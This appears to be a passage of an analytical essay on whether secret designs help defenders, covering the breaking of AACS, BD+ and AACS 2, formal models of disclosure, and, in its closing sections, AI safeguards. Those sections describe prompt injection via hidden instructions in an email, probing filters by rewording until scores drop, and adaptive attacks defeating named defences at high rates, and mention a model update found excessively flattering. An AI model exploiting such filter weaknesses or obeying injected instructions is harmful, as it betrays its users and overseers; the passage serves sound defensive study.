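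Naor and colleagues also showed that, if the underlying ciphers are sound, revoked players learn nothing about a new disc even if they all pool their keys. HDCP lacked this protection, since about forty pooled keys were enough to recover its master secret.

### What reviewers found in the specification

Outsiders examined AACS much sooner than they had examined HDCP. AACS LA dated its first public revision April 2005, and Independent Security Evaluators' *Content Protection for Optical Media* (2005) appeared on 3 May. While assessing an additional security layer for discs, the firm reported several flaws in AACS. In the next revision, from February 2006, AACS LA made PC drives and player programs check each other, instead of only one checking the other. AACS LA didn't record in its revision history whether outside criticism prompted the change.

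Sui later found three weaknesses in the new two-way check, including an opening for an attacker between the drive and the program, and proposed a repaired version. These design flaws concerned who could communicate with the drive. Neither review reported a way to decrypt a film without a key, and the attackers of 2006 and 2007 found a simpler method than either review described.

### Keys in a computer's memory

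AACS LA licensed software players for PCs, including WinDVD and PowerDVD. Such a program has to load its keys into the computer's memory to use them, however well it hides them on the hard disk. The computer's owner can copy that memory to a file and search it for the keys.

| Date | Event, mostly as Sui records it |
|---|---|
| April 2006 | the first HD DVD films go on sale, followed by Blu-ray in June |
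| 27 December 2006 | attackers begin reading title keys from WinDVD and PowerDVD |
| 11 February 2007 | attackers read processing keys that open every disc on sale |
| 24 February 2007 | attackers read some of WinDVD's device keys |
| 16 April 2007 | AACS LA announces that it has revoked the software players' keys |
| 23 May 2007 | a new processing key appears on the web |
| 7 September 2007 | AACS LA revokes the new key |

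The title keys caused only limited damage, because someone able to extract the key had to buy each film and post its key online before other people could decrypt their own copies. In February, someone using the name Arnezami found a processing key, which was far more useful because it worked for all HD DVD and Blu-ray discs then available.

AACS LA could have limited the damage from such a leak by using different sets of processing keys on different discs. Arnezami would then have needed to extract many keys to open them all. Instead, Felten reported in Princeton CITP's *AACS*, all existing discs seemed to list the same 512 processing keys. Each player could compute exactly one of them, and any one was enough to play a disc. Felten could not explain why AACS LA had designed the system to allow different sets and then not used them. Some of his readers suspected that the companies' production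 software was not ready. Another saw no point in tracing leaks when everyone knew they came from the same two software players.

AACS LA also tried to suppress the published key, which was only sixteen bytes long and far easier to copy than the films it unlocked. Around May 2007 it sent websites letters claiming that the key was an illegal circumvention tool under the DMCA. Digg, a site where users recommended web pages, began removing links to it. Freedom to Tinker's *Why the 09ers Are So Upset* describes how Digg's users then posted the key faster than staff could delete it, until links to it filled the front page. Digg gave in, and its founder posted the key himself.

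By then AACS LA had already announced that it had revoked the key for new discs. The letters still had a purpose only because the key could decrypt all the old discs.

### Why revocation could not catch up

A stolen key still opens discs already sold, because AACS LA can't change their media key blocks. Sui considered whether cryptographers could design a scheme that keeps a leaked key from opening earlier films, but the known schemes would also stop honest customers from playing their old discs.

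One partial exception is that a PC drive will not send the volume identifier to a player program that AACS LA has revoked. The drive reads revocation lists from discs and stores the newest one, so playing one new film can make it block a revoked program even for old films. This blocked some unofficial players, but according to the slides on the CCC's site, people found new credentials for player programs every few months or modified their drives.

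Revocation was also slow. Manufacturers needed time to redesign their programs, because without a redesign attackers could have extracted the replacement keys in the same way as the stolen ones. Under its interim licence, AACS LA gave manufacturers 90 days' notice before revoking their keys. Attackers published the May 2007 key only 37 days after AACS LA announced the first revocation, and that key remained valid for 107 days.

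Independent Security Evaluators had warned of this problem before the first disc was on sale. Revoking one player works well if each player is hard to break, but once someone finds a method that works on a whole model, other players of that model are easy to break. AACS LA could revoke the entire model, but this would also punish everyone who had bought one. Makers of software players could at least send their customers an update.

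AACS LA also has to know which keys to revoke. A published processing key narrows the source down to one of 512 groups of players, or about 0.2 percent of all players. But an attacker who keeps the processing key private and publishes only title keys or the decrypted film reveals much less about the source, because every player obtains the same title key from an ordinary disc.

The Antigua company SlySoft sold a program, AnyDVD HD, that decrypted nearly all high-definition discs using keys that AACS LA had not yet revoked. Sui thought that AACS LA was probably still trying to work out which keys these were. According to the slides on the CCC's site, SlySoft broke new media key blocks faster than AACS LA could issue them. In principle, AACS LA could have looked for these keys by making test discs that only some groups of players could decrypt and seeing which ones AnyDVD HD opened. Naor and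 colleagues designed their scheme to allow such tests. But AACS LA could not use them against an attacker who extracts title keys at home and never distributes a program.

AACS had a second tracing method, called sequence keys, for this situation. The studio makes several versions of a few short scenes, with differences that viewers don't notice, and each player can decrypt only one version of each scene. A pirated copy therefore contains clues about which player produced it. Independent Security Evaluators calculated that AACS LA would probably need four to six films from the same player to identify it. To avoid identification, an attacker could buy a new player now and then, mix scenes from several players, or cut the marked scenes and lose 10 to 30 seconds of the film. In February 2007, Felten had not seen any discs that used sequence keys. AACS LA later introduced a new kind of media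 key block with better tracing, but discs still had to carry the old kind of data for older players.

### BD+ and code on the disc

In 2005, Independent Security Evaluators assessed an additional layer called Self-Protecting Digital Content, a proposal from the company Cryptography Research to put security code on each disc. The proposal became the basis for BD+, which the Blu-ray companies added to AACS. The player runs the disc's code on a virtual machine, a simulated computer that works the same way in every brand of player.

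A studio can respond to an attack without revoking anyone by putting a new program on its next film's disc. If attackers have found a flaw in one model of player, the program can check whether it is running on that model, for example by measuring how fast the disc drive moves. It can then install a repair, ask for an authorisation code or refuse to decrypt. Because each film can carry a different program, an attacker who has defeated one may have to start again with the next.

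The evaluators described the protection offered by BD+'s predecessor as time-limited. They thought piracy did the most financial damage in "the first few weeks" after a film's release, so the system would succeed if attackers needed longer than that to break the protection on each film.

BD+ Technologies announced BD+ on 28 June 2007. Sui reports that one analyst expected it to last ten years, but that on 7 November, just over four months after the announcement, SlySoft released a version of AnyDVD HD that could copy any BD+ disc. The release contradicted the claim that a break would affect only one film and one player.

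BD+ was used on the same discs as AACS but had a confidential specification, and SlySoft still broke it in 2007. It is harder to tell whether secrecy slowed SlySoft down, because the company already had experience with AACS and a commercial reason to hurry. Sui's account ends in 2008, and studios could put new code on every later disc, so that one success doesn't show how much delay BD+ achieved over its lifetime.

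### AACS 2, with a secret specification

AACS LA stopped publishing the specification with AACS 2, the version for Ultra HD Blu-ray, which arrived in 2015. By then attackers had extracted new AACS keys after each revocation, from sources such as software updates and the firmware of the PlayStation 3. Batori explained in *Full AACSess*, a 2023 talk, that companies had to sign strict non-disclosure agreements before they could see the AACS 2 specification.

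AACS LA also changed where software players kept their keys. PowerDVD, the only licensed program for Ultra HD discs on a PC, had to use Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX). SGX lets a processor run a program inside an *enclave*, an area of memory that the computer's owner and operating system are not supposed to be able to read. The processor can also sign a statement about what is running there. CyberLink, which makes PowerDVD, sent AACS 2 keys to a computer only after receiving such a statement, so that the keys would never appear in ordinary memory.

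In 2022, *SoK* (better known as SGX.Fail), by van Schaik, Seto and colleagues, showed how this arrangement failed. Researchers had already discovered several ways to read secrets out of enclaves. The team used one on an older Intel processor to obtain the key the processor used to sign its statements. They then signed a false statement for a copy of CyberLink's program running outside any enclave. CyberLink's server sent that copy working AACS 2 keys, which the team used to play an unmodified Ultra HD disc in a free media player on Linux, on a computer without SGX.

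Intel had published a fix for the flaw, and SGX allows a server to reject processors that lack the latest fixes. CyberLink accepted them anyway, probably because rejecting them would have locked out many of its customers. SGX fixes come as updates from the motherboard maker, and most people never install them. The researchers examined six motherboard makers and found that it took about 52 days after Intel disclosed a flaw for updates to cover half of their products. The researchers expected PowerDVD to keep accepting unpatched machines.

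Van Schaik and colleagues also published the first public description of AACS 2. They found it similar to the original, but with newer ciphers, a different way of deriving the media key and better tracing. They judged AACS 2 "technically well designed" and blamed its failure on its reliance on SGX.

This suggests that AACS LA gained little by keeping the specification secret. Attackers broke the original AACS in about eight months, while the AACS 2 design stayed unpublished for about seven years, but AACS 2 also protected its keys much better. When that protection failed, the design came out too, because CyberLink's server sent the key to the encrypted AACS 2 code in the same data as the other keys. PowerDVD also contained a nearly identical, unprotected copy of the code, which the researchers think was a debugging file that CyberLink shipped by mistake. Seven years of secrecy might have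 helped a weak design, but the researchers didn't find this one weak.

Licensed playback on PCs has since been disappearing for other reasons. Intel removed SGX from its processors starting with the eleventh generation, and it confirms on a support page reviewed in April 2022 that newer machines can't play Ultra HD discs. CyberLink told users that the licence requires hardware protection and that SGX was the only kind available. Someone who buys a new PC and a disc drive therefore has no licensed way to play these discs, though an unlicensed program may be able to play them.

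The little public evidence about AACS 2 since then comes from anonymous users. In the forum thread *AACSv2 UHD DRM finally fully cracked?*, users of the disc-copying program MakeMKV wrote in February 2024 that nobody had made any AACS 2 device keys public. They were using keys that each worked for only one disc. If they are right, copying Ultra HD films depends on someone obtaining a key for each title, as copying HD DVDs did in January 2007, before Arnezami's discovery.

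### Sound cryptography and a few days' delay

The cryptography in AACS has held up. Attackers obtained keys from products, and no published attack on AES or the subset difference method would make this unnecessary. Revoked keys did not open later discs, as the designers intended. AACS LA blamed the leaks on poor software, and it was right that the design was not at fault.

The published specification also gave attackers some help. It listed the key lengths and explained how to check whether a media key was correct, which made it easier to search a computer's memory for keys. But the attackers found their keys in programs that had to contain the whole decryption procedure anyway. People had already extracted both the CSS cipher and a key from such a program, so keeping the AACS specification secret would probably have added some weeks or months to the attackers' work.

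AACS did much worse at preventing copying. By the end of 2007, anyone could buy a SlySoft program that copied nearly every disc on the market. In a talk that year, the Electronic Frontier Foundation concluded that AACS would not stop large-scale piracy but was a powerful tool for controlling which devices could play films. The foundation was campaigning against such systems, but SlySoft's program supports its conclusion about piracy.

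The studios' best reply is that AACS only had to delay copying while a film was new. Independent Security Evaluators made this argument for the forerunner of BD+, and it applies equally well here. AACS LA's own design criteria include robustness and the ability to recover from an attack, but not delay. Revocation provides that ability to recover only if it keeps attackers out for long enough to matter.

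The dates from 2007 allow a rough estimate of how long new films stayed protected. Attackers published a new key 37 days after AACS LA announced its first revocation, and AACS LA took another 107 days to revoke that key. A film released just after the first revocation had up to 37 days of protection, while a film released after 23 May had none because its key was already public. If studios released films evenly over those 144 days, the average film was protected for less than five days. This assumes that new discs used the new media key block immediately and that nobody had unpublished keys. SlySoft did have some, so the delay was probably even shorter for its customers.

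AACS LA would have gained something by revoking keys faster. If it had revoked the second key after 30 days, the average would have risen to about ten days. But it would have gained more from players whose keys were harder to find. If attackers had needed 100 days to find a new key, the average would have been about 24 days, even with the slow revocation.

AACS LA took the second approach with AACS 2, which may be delaying copying for longer. In an undated post on the VideoHelp Forum, a user describes trying to copy a disc of the 2025 film *Mickey 17*. The copying program had no key for it yet, although it copied an older disc. The user was in no hurry and expected a key eventually.

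## Formal models of whether secrecy helps the defender

The two versions of AACS differed in hardware as well as secrecy, so comparing them can't show what secrecy contributed. Most of the other cases have a similar problem. Park and Park (2026), in *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"*, suspect that this is one reason nobody has rigorously tested the security community's rule against hidden designs. A researcher would have to know how an open system would have fared if its owner had kept the design secret. A mathematical model allows that comparison if its assumptions fit the system.

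### The premises on each side

The case for secrecy starts from the premise, which Hall and colleagues grant, that a hidden design makes an attacker spend time or money. It also relies on two premises that are easier to doubt, that the amount spent is large compared with what the attacker hopes to gain and that each new attacker has to spend it again. With CSS, nobody else had to spend it once the source code was on a public mailing list.

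The case against secrecy depends on how people behave. Bellovin and Bush argued that owners are less likely to repair hidden flaws and attackers are more likely to exploit them, partly because news of a flaw spreads quickly in parts of the hacker subculture, where people gain status by passing it on. Professionals who keep the news to themselves leave other defenders unaware. This argument assumes that friendly analysts would study the design if they could. With HDCP, they took a while to do so.

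Critics also say that secrecy hides poor work. In a 2004 article that Park and Park quote, Schneier wrote that software companies used to deny their bugs and leave them unfixed, until people began routinely publishing the bugs. The secret radio cipher TEA1 fits this criticism, but the equally secret TEA2 doesn't, so some designers do good work even when secrecy would let them get away with bad work.

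The last argument is that a single leak ends the protection for good. This argument is very strong for anything sold in a shop, since every buyer has a copy to take apart. It is weaker for software that stays on a company's servers, because outsiders see only its output.

These points can all be true of the same lock. If secrecy slows down both attackers and friendly analysts, whether it helps the defender depends on which group it slows down more.

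### Anderson's equivalence theorem

Ross Anderson, a computer scientist at Cambridge, showed that under ideal conditions, opening a system lets attackers discover flaws faster but helps the defenders exactly as much. In *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)* (2005), he recalls proving this in May 2002 from the standard assumptions of reliability growth theory, which describes how a program fails less often as testers find and remove its bugs.

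A simplified example shows how this can happen. Suppose the time needed to find the next flaw grows in proportion to the testing already done. After 10,000 hours of testing on an open system, an attacker needs about another 10,000 hours to find a flaw that the testers missed. If the system is closed instead, suppose testers and attackers both work four times slower. The testers' 10,000 hours then achieve only as much as 2,500 hours on the open system, so finding the next flaw would take an attacker about 2,500 hours if the system were open. Because it is closed, the attacker needs four times as long, which is again about 10,000 hours.

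In the abstract of his 2002 paper, *Security in Open versus Closed Systems*, Anderson suggested using the model to understand cases where something upsets the balance. Some readers took the theorem to mean that open systems are never better than closed ones, which is a broader claim than he intended.

Content locks depart from it in at least two ways. One is that a licensing body's own engineers have the specification whether or not the public does, so secrecy slows down only outsiders. In the example above, the testers would keep the full benefit of their 10,000 hours, while the attacker would need 40,000. This favours secrecy if the engineers look for flaws. There is little sign that they did so with CSS, and the licence discouraged licensees from trying.

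The theorem also suits large programs with many small bugs, but a cipher or handshake may have a single fatal flaw. Suppose that reviewers of a closed design have a 10 percent chance of finding such a flaw before release, and that opening the design makes everyone ten times as fast. The reviewers' chance rises to 65 percent (1 − 0.9^10), so the flaw survives 35 percent of the time instead of 90 percent. But attackers are also ten times as fast, so on balance they at first find flaws almost four times as fast as before. If the reviewers of the closed design had a 60 percent chance instead, the flaw would survive opening in only about 1 in 10,000 cases, and the attackers' greater speed would hardly matter.

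When a design has a single fatal flaw, publishing the design helps the defender a great deal if capable people are already looking for flaws, and may do harm if hardly anyone is. Unlike HDCP, AES had that kind of attention before the studios adopted it.

### Swire on what attackers learn

Peter Swire, a law professor who had been the Clinton administration's chief counselor for privacy, began *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (2004) with two clichés that contradict each other. Computer security experts say "there is no security through obscurity," while the military says "loose lips sink ships."

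According to *Swire on Disclosure* (Shostack + Friends Blog, 2004), Swire traced the disagreement over whether secrecy helps the defender to each camp's assumptions. He then listed factors that make secrecy more or less useful, rating each high or low. One factor, which he called L, is how much an attacker learns from each attack. Secrecy is very valuable in surveillance, for example, because people who don't know their calls are tapped learn nothing about the wiretap by making more calls.

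For a content lock, L is about as high as it can be, because the owner of a player can attack it at home as often as they like, keep every result and never alert the licensing body. A company that runs an AI model on its own servers can count a user's attempts and close the account. The attacker still learns from each reply, but may not get many replies before the account is closed.

Swire had also concluded that computer security and physical security don't necessarily differ. Aitel (2004), who worked at the security company Immunity, replied that this was wrong, because people know when someone has stolen their chair but may not know when someone has hacked them. His objection matters for L because if the defender can't see the attacks, only the attacker learns from them, and a design that has been secret for years may have failed long ago without its owner knowing.

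Swire's later article, *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons* (2006), divides an owner's reasons for disclosure into two largely independent parts, its effect on security and its effect on competition. A licensing body can therefore choose secrecy because it helps control device makers, even if it weakens the copy protection. This means outsiders can't treat a company's decision to hide a design as good evidence that hiding it improves security.

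### Good and bad hackers choosing a target

Park and Park model how hackers choose which system to examine, a choice that Anderson's theorem takes as given. In their model, a good hacker who finds a flaw reports it so that the owner can fix it, and a bad one exploits or sells it. Each hacker examines one system or none. Examining an open system is free, while examining a closed one costs *k*. Whoever finds a flaw first wins a prize, which is usually larger for a bad hacker. They base this difference on interviews in which ethical hackers described turning down "life-changing money" for their discoveries.

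When several hackers examine the same system, their chances depend on skill. If hacker *i* has skill s_i, the probability that *i* finds a flaw first is

p_i = w(s_i) / [w(s_1) + w(s_2) + … + w(s_n)]

where *n* is the number of hackers examining the system and *w* is a function that gives more weight to greater skill. Hackers of equal skill have equal chances, and one who works alone is certain to win.

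The following illustration uses invented numbers. There is one good hacker and one bad hacker, equally skilled. The prize is worth 2 to the good one and 10 to the bad one. The table shows what each can expect to earn:

| Choice | Good hacker | Bad hacker |
|---|---|---|
| open system, alone | 2 | 10 |
| open system, shared | 1 | 5 |
| closed system, alone, at a cost of 3 | −1 | 7 |
| closed system, alone, at a cost of 6 | −4 | 4 |

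When the cost is 3, the good hacker would lose money on the closed system, so he stays with the open one. The bad hacker can share the open system and expect 5, or study the closed one alone and earn 7, so he chooses the latter. Only the bad hacker then studies the closed system, even though its owner closed it to keep attackers out.

An owner who makes a system harder to examine first drives away the people who would gain least from examining it, and these are mostly the people who would have reported its flaws. Economists call this adverse selection. When an insurer raises its prices, healthy customers leave first because they expect to get the least from a policy.

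When the cost is 6, the bad hacker would earn only 4 on the closed system, so he stays with the open one. Nobody examines the closed system, and it is now the safer of the two. Park and Park's result for two hackers applies only when the bad hacker's prize is at least twice the cost. The prize of 10 meets that condition when the cost is 3 but not when it is 6.

The outcome changes if a second good hacker joins and the cost stays at 6. The bad hacker's chance on the open system falls to one in three, so his expected payoff there is only 3.33. He moves to the closed system, where he earns 4. The full theorem needs many hackers because, as more of them work on the open system, one eventually finds the closed system worth the cost.

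In the full model, hackers differ in skill and motivation, so some good hackers want the prize very much and some bad ones hardly care. The number of hackers is random and there can be many systems. Park and Park study equilibria, in which no hacker could do better by changing targets alone. In every equilibrium of the version with one open and one closed system:

- If somebody finds a flaw in a system, the finder is more likely to be good if the system is open.
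- With enough hackers, the overall chance that a good hacker gets there first is higher for the open system.
- With enough hackers, the overall chance that a bad hacker gets there first is higher for the closed system. This also requires that very strong motivation is more common among bad hackers than among good ones.

Park and Park also estimated how many hackers are enough. They assumed that one hacker in five is bad, set the bad hackers' average reward at 2, and varied the good hackers' average reward, the cost of examining the closed system and the advantage that skill gives:

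| Good hackers' average reward | Hackers needed, easiest case | Hackers needed, hardest case |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 6 | 28 |
| 1.5 | 8 | 63 |
| 1.9 | 15 | 4,303 |

These numbers are upper limits, so fewer hackers may be enough. ChatGPT produced them, and Park and Park checked each one with a separate program. The theorem holds with few hackers when bad hackers gain much more than good ones, but it may take thousands when the two groups want nearly the same thing.

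### Testing the assumptions on content locks

The two best-known breaks of copy protection are consistent with the theorem. The analysts who first broke HDCP, whose design was public, built no copying device, while the first people to work out the secret design of CSS released DeCSS, a program that decrypts DVDs. But two cases are weak evidence, and some of the model's assumptions don't suit copy protection well.

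In the model, examining an open system takes no effort, at least for some good hackers. If it takes everyone even a little effort, then as the number of hackers grows, only the most motivated examine either system, and the difference between the systems may disappear. Park and Park acknowledge this but expect their result to hold for realistic numbers of hackers. Reading the HDCP specification took Crosby very little effort, but finding a weakness in a strong cipher can take experts years.

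The law also made these locks riskier to examine. Park and Park judge a system's openness by both its documentation and its owner's attitude, such as whether the owner promises not to sue researchers. By that standard HDCP was only half open, since Ferguson withheld his findings for fear of the DMCA. Legal risk falls most heavily on people who publish under their own names, but the model assumes the same cost for both kinds of hacker. Real adverse selection could therefore be stronger than in the model.

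It is also unclear which hackers count as bad. SlySoft fits the model's description because it made money from breaking AACS. But the people who leaked the HDCP master key posted it for free, and Linux programmers wanted CSS open so that they could watch their own discs. Neither group expected to get rich or wanted the licensing body to repair anything. The model can include them as strongly motivated hackers whose discoveries harm the owner, but then the argument that crime pays better than honest research no longer explains why they tried harder.

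Park and Park call a system more secure if a good hacker is more likely to find its flaws first, because the owner can then fix them. The most serious problem is that their model leaves out what happens after the discovery, which often decides the outcome for a content lock. Good hackers found HDCP's flaws first, but the licensing body deployed it anyway. Even a willing licensing body can't give new keys to millions of players already sold. By then, a good hacker's discovery may have much the same effect as a bad hacker's, except that it gives the next version's designers a chance to learn from it.

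Park and Park raise a related concern about software in general. AI tools now find flaws faster than developers can fix them, so good hackers may feel less rewarded for reporting them. They argue that this would strengthen their result, because good hackers would become even less willing to make the effort to examine closed systems. This is right about who finds the flaws, but if owners leave reported flaws unfixed, a system is also less protected when a good hacker finds its flaws first.

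### One copy is enough

*The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution*, a 2002 paper by Biddle, England and colleagues at Microsoft, weakens the case for copy protection whether its design is secret or published. It uses "darknet" for all the ways people share digital content, from file-sharing networks to copied discs and emailed passwords. According to *Microsoft examines the Darknet*, a report on the Linux news site LWN, the engineers presented the paper at a DRM workshop and concluded that attempts to shut the darknet down would probably fail.

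Freedom to Tinker (2002) summarised the argument, which it called "break once, infringe anywhere", in three steps. Nobody can stop file sharing as long as people want to share files. Where file sharing is common, copy protection has to be perfect, since one unprotected copy can supply everyone who wants it. There is little hope of building perfect copy protection.

Suppose a million people buy a film and one buyer in 100,000 is able and willing to break its copy protection. On average there are ten such buyers, and the chance that there are none is about 1 in 22,000. If secrecy makes them ten times rarer, the chance that nobody breaks the protection rises to 37 percent. If it makes them a hundred times rarer, the chance is 90 percent. A better design that made them equally rare would have the same effect, since only the number of such buyers matters. A fivefold increase in difficulty would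 be a great success against burglary but achieves almost nothing against copying.

This also limits what the studios could learn from Park and Park. Knowing that a bad hacker is more likely to succeed against a closed system than an open one doesn't help much if some bad hacker will almost certainly succeed against either. SlySoft broke both AACS, whose design was public, and BD+, whose design was not. But the darknet argument doesn't account for delay, which may be all a studio needs from copy protection.

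### When revealing a defence helps the attacker

An experiment on AI models found a case in which secrecy does help. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum, 2026, first released in November 2025) studied adversarial examples, which are pictures altered too slightly for a person to notice but enough to make a model misidentify what they show. An attacker without access to the target model can make such a picture using a stand-in model and hope it also fools the target.

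An owner can train a model to resist these pictures, and attackers can choose a stand-in with or without such training. Fenaux and colleagues tested nine attacks on 181 models and two standard collections of images. On average, the attacks worked better when the stand-in and the target were both defended or both undefended. On one collection, undefended targets misidentified 77.4 percent of the pictures when the stand-in was undefended and 25.3 percent when it was defended. Defended targets misidentified 14.8 percent with an undefended stand-in and 20.4 percent with a defended one. So an attacker gains from knowing whether the target has a defence, even without knowing what the defence is.

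Fenaux and colleagues used game theory to work out how much this knowledge is worth. For one of the stronger attacks on the other collection, ImageNet, the targets made these errors:

| Attacker's stand-in | Target undefended | Target defended |
|---|---|---|
| undefended | 58.16% | 30.01% |
| defended | 34.84% | 36.41% |

If the owner announces that its model is defended, the attacker picks a defended stand-in and causes an error rate of 36.41 percent. If the owner says nothing, it can lower that rate slightly by leaving the model undefended 21.53 percent of the time. A defended or undefended stand-in then causes the same average error rate, 36.07 percent, so the attacker can't gain by switching. Announcing the defense therefore raises the error rate by 0.34 percentage points.

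Openness left the owner worse off in 11 of the 18 combinations of attack and image collection, by between 0.02 and 1.04 points. When the attacker could also choose the best of the nine attacks, openness left the owner 0.18 points worse off on ImageNet and no worse off on the other collection.

These losses are small, and openness could never help in Fenaux and colleagues' game because a transparent owner could announce only one definite choice, defended or undefended. They note that the attacker's advantage can't be negative under that restriction.

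An owner could instead announce that the model is undefended 21.53 percent of the time, but keep secret whether it is defended on a given day. In a game where one side's gain is the other's loss, a basic theorem of game theory implies that the owner loses nothing by announcing the best odds. This is another case of Kerckhoffs's principle, with the odds as part of the public design and each day's choice acting as the key.

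Secrecy helps the defender much more when attackers guess wrong about the defence. Earlier benchmarks had used only undefended stand-ins for the target. On the smaller image collection, the best attack using an undefended stand-in raised the error rate of defended targets by 4.61 points, while the best attack using a defended one raised it by 17.19. An owner would therefore have been much safer against attackers who followed the benchmarks than against attackers who knew about the defence, but only until the first group tried a defended stand-in.

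### Whether the models conflict

Park and Park's theorem and the experiment on image classifiers address different questions, though they seem to support opposite advice. Park and Park examine who finds a flaw first when hackers can choose their targets, while Fenaux and colleagues measure how often an attack succeeds once the attacker has chosen a target. The game Fenaux and colleagues use has no friendly analysts or repairs, so openness can't benefit the owner. In Park and Park's model, openness makes a system easier to examine but doesn't make an attack more damaging.

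Both results can therefore hold for the same system. An owner who discloses a defence might lose a third of a percentage point immediately and gain more over the next year from flaws that outsiders report. The owner might instead lose more than they gain if few outsiders look or the flaws are hard to fix. Park and Park prove which system is safer, but not by how much in any real case, so nobody can subtract one effect from the other.

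The two papers also concern different kinds of secret. In Park and Park's closed system, the secret is how the system works, whereas the owner of the image classifier hides a single choice that the owner can quickly change. An owner could follow both papers by publishing the design and keeping the current settings secret.

### Which lessons carry over to AI

Hall and colleagues find three parallels between computer security and AI. In both fields, systems are too complex to describe completely, so developers should state what a safeguard does not protect against as well as what it does. Both fields also benefit when outsiders look for flaws and have a safe way to report them. Finally, both produce systems that people can't avoid using and can't evaluate for themselves, so public trust has to come from outside checks.

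The parallel about outsiders is closest to Park and Park's model. Hall and colleagues report that the terms of service of many prominent AI tools forbid or discourage the work needed to find flaws. Such terms make that work harder mainly for researchers who obey them, as did the CSS licence and the threats over the SDMI contest.

The history of anonymisation shows why outside attacks can be useful even when experts already suspect a problem. Organisations published supposedly anonymous records, including the viewing histories of Netflix customers, despite doubts some people had voiced about the methods. The organisations became more careful only after researchers identified individuals in the data. By then nobody could take the data back, just as nobody can take back a film once it is on the darknet.

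Other lessons apply less well to AI models. Kerckhoffs's principle requires a line between a public design and a secret key, but a model's behaviour depends partly on its training data, which may include private information. Publishing everything an analyst needs might therefore expose people who never agreed to it. It is also harder to decide whom to tell about a flaw. If a model has memorised someone's personal data, the developer, the owner of the data and the person concerned all have a stake, and they may want different things.

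Hall and colleagues also point out that developers train and filter AI models using numerical measures of good behaviour. Once people know such a measure, they can aim for a good score without the behaviour it is meant to track. Hall and colleagues know of no good analogue in security research. The watermark contests come close, though, because entrants could tailor their changes to get the answer they wanted from the detector. A filter that scores requests to an AI model could be attacked in the same way, which is a reason to limit access to the filter even if its general design is public.

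How easily flaws can be repaired is the hardest part of the comparison to judge. Hall and colleagues mention a suggestion that AI may resemble biosecurity more than computer security, because flaws in AI and biosecurity are both difficult to fix. But a company that hosts its own model can change it for every user at once. It can't do this for an open-weight model, which anyone can download and alter, because copies already downloaded stay as they are, like discs a studio has already sold.

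## Experiments on AI safeguards against attackers who know the design

A company that hosts an AI model usually protects it in several layers. It trains the model to refuse harmful requests and adds filters, often smaller models that score each request or answer and block any that look harmful. It can also monitor accounts for suspicious use.

Once a company releases a model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour, anyone who runs the model themselves can leave out the filters and monitoring. Developers of open-weight models therefore try to build protection into the weights. Some remove dangerous subjects from the training data. Others use tamper-resistant training, which is meant to keep a safeguard working even if someone trains the model further.

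Researchers can test the same AI safeguard against attackers who know different amounts about it, which nobody could do with CSS or AACS.

### The missing key

Like many recent watermarks, refusal training and filters have no separate key for the owner to keep secret. Training encodes the boundary between what the model allows and what it refuses across millions or billions of weights. A company can keep those weights secret on its server, but secrecy alone doesn't make them a key. According to *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing learned defences, a secret should generally be easy for the owner to replace, and an attacker who queries the system shouldn't be able to extract any information about it.

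Replacing a filter's weights offers less protection than replacing an encryption key. If the company trains a new filter on similar examples, the boundary between allowed and blocked requests will be much the same, and many old attacks will still work. Every answer also reveals which side of the boundary a request fell on. Guessing 127 of the 128 bits of an AES key correctly produces gibberish, just as a random guess does, but someone who rewords a request and sees the filter's score drop knows that the rewording helped, as with the watermark detectors.

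Researchers have tried adding a secret key to AI defences. *Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks* (2018) proposed an image classifier with a secret component, which should stay secure even if the attacker knows the architecture, has the training data and sees every output. *The Taboo Trap* (2018) proposed detecting manipulated images by watching for unusual activity inside the model. Its key determines which activity to watch, and the owner can change the key after an attack, though attackers may still learn something about it from the system's outputs. *A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2018) argued that secret designs make attacks harder, but that an adaptive attacker, who devises an attack for one particular defence, can get around them.

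A fixed rule outside the model can do better. *Composable Trust for Language Models* (2026) tested a system in which such a rule decides whether an AI agent may carry out an action. An attacking model made 12 attempts to get an action authorised, some with an insider's knowledge of the system, and all failed. Twelve attempts would be weak evidence alone, but an exhaustive check of the rule gave the same result. The rule doesn't have to be secret, but it suits only questions with a definite answer, such as whether a user has permission to send a payment. Nobody has a fixed rule for whether an answer about chemistry would help a poisoner, so companies have to use learned filters for that.

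*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) discusses two ways of adding a real key to models that people run themselves. A developer could tie the model to particular secure chips. This would be another content lock, and it might fail as Intel's SGX did with Ultra HD discs. Or the developer could release the model in encrypted form, so that it works only on inputs that the developer has encrypted. Existing methods for this can handle models with tens of millions of parameters, but even small language models now have hundreds of millions or more.

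### How much the attacker knows

Attackers of AI models fall into roughly the same groups as attackers of content locks:

| What the attacker has | Example with a content lock | Example with an AI model |
|---|---|---|
| queries only | an SDMI contestant with an online detector | a user of a hosted chatbot with undisclosed safeguards |
| queries and the design | a reader of the AACS specification who has no keys | a user who has read a paper describing the safeguards |
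| everything | someone who has read all the secrets in a player | anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model |

A good cipher, such as the one in AACS, remains secure in the second case.

Someone who downloads an open-weight model is better placed to defeat its protections than someone who bought a player. The buyer had to find a key that the manufacturer had tried to hide, whereas the weights come as an ordinary file that the developer expects people to alter. The developer also can't take the file back once people have downloaded it. Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI models. When outside tests found that an April 2025 update had made GPT-4o excessively flattering, OpenAI restored an earlier version. It can't do the same for copies people have already downloaded of its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which was being downloaded more than three million times a month.

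A company that hosts its model can at least keep the safeguards secret, and the experiments give some idea of what that is worth.

### Twelve defences against adaptive attackers

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., October 2025), by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other institutions, tested 12 recent defences. Some address jailbreaks, in which users try to get harmful answers. Others address prompt injection, in which an outsider hides instructions in, say, an email, so that an AI agent reading it will work for the outsider instead of the user.

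The designers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero. But they had usually tested against a fixed list of known attacks, or against general-purpose attack programs with little computing time. Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence and set no tight limit on computing:

| Kind of defence | Name | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| added instructions to the model | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | above 95% |
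| | RPO | 96% and 98%, with two methods |
| training on examples of attacks | Circuit Breakers | 100% |
| | StruQ | every case tested |
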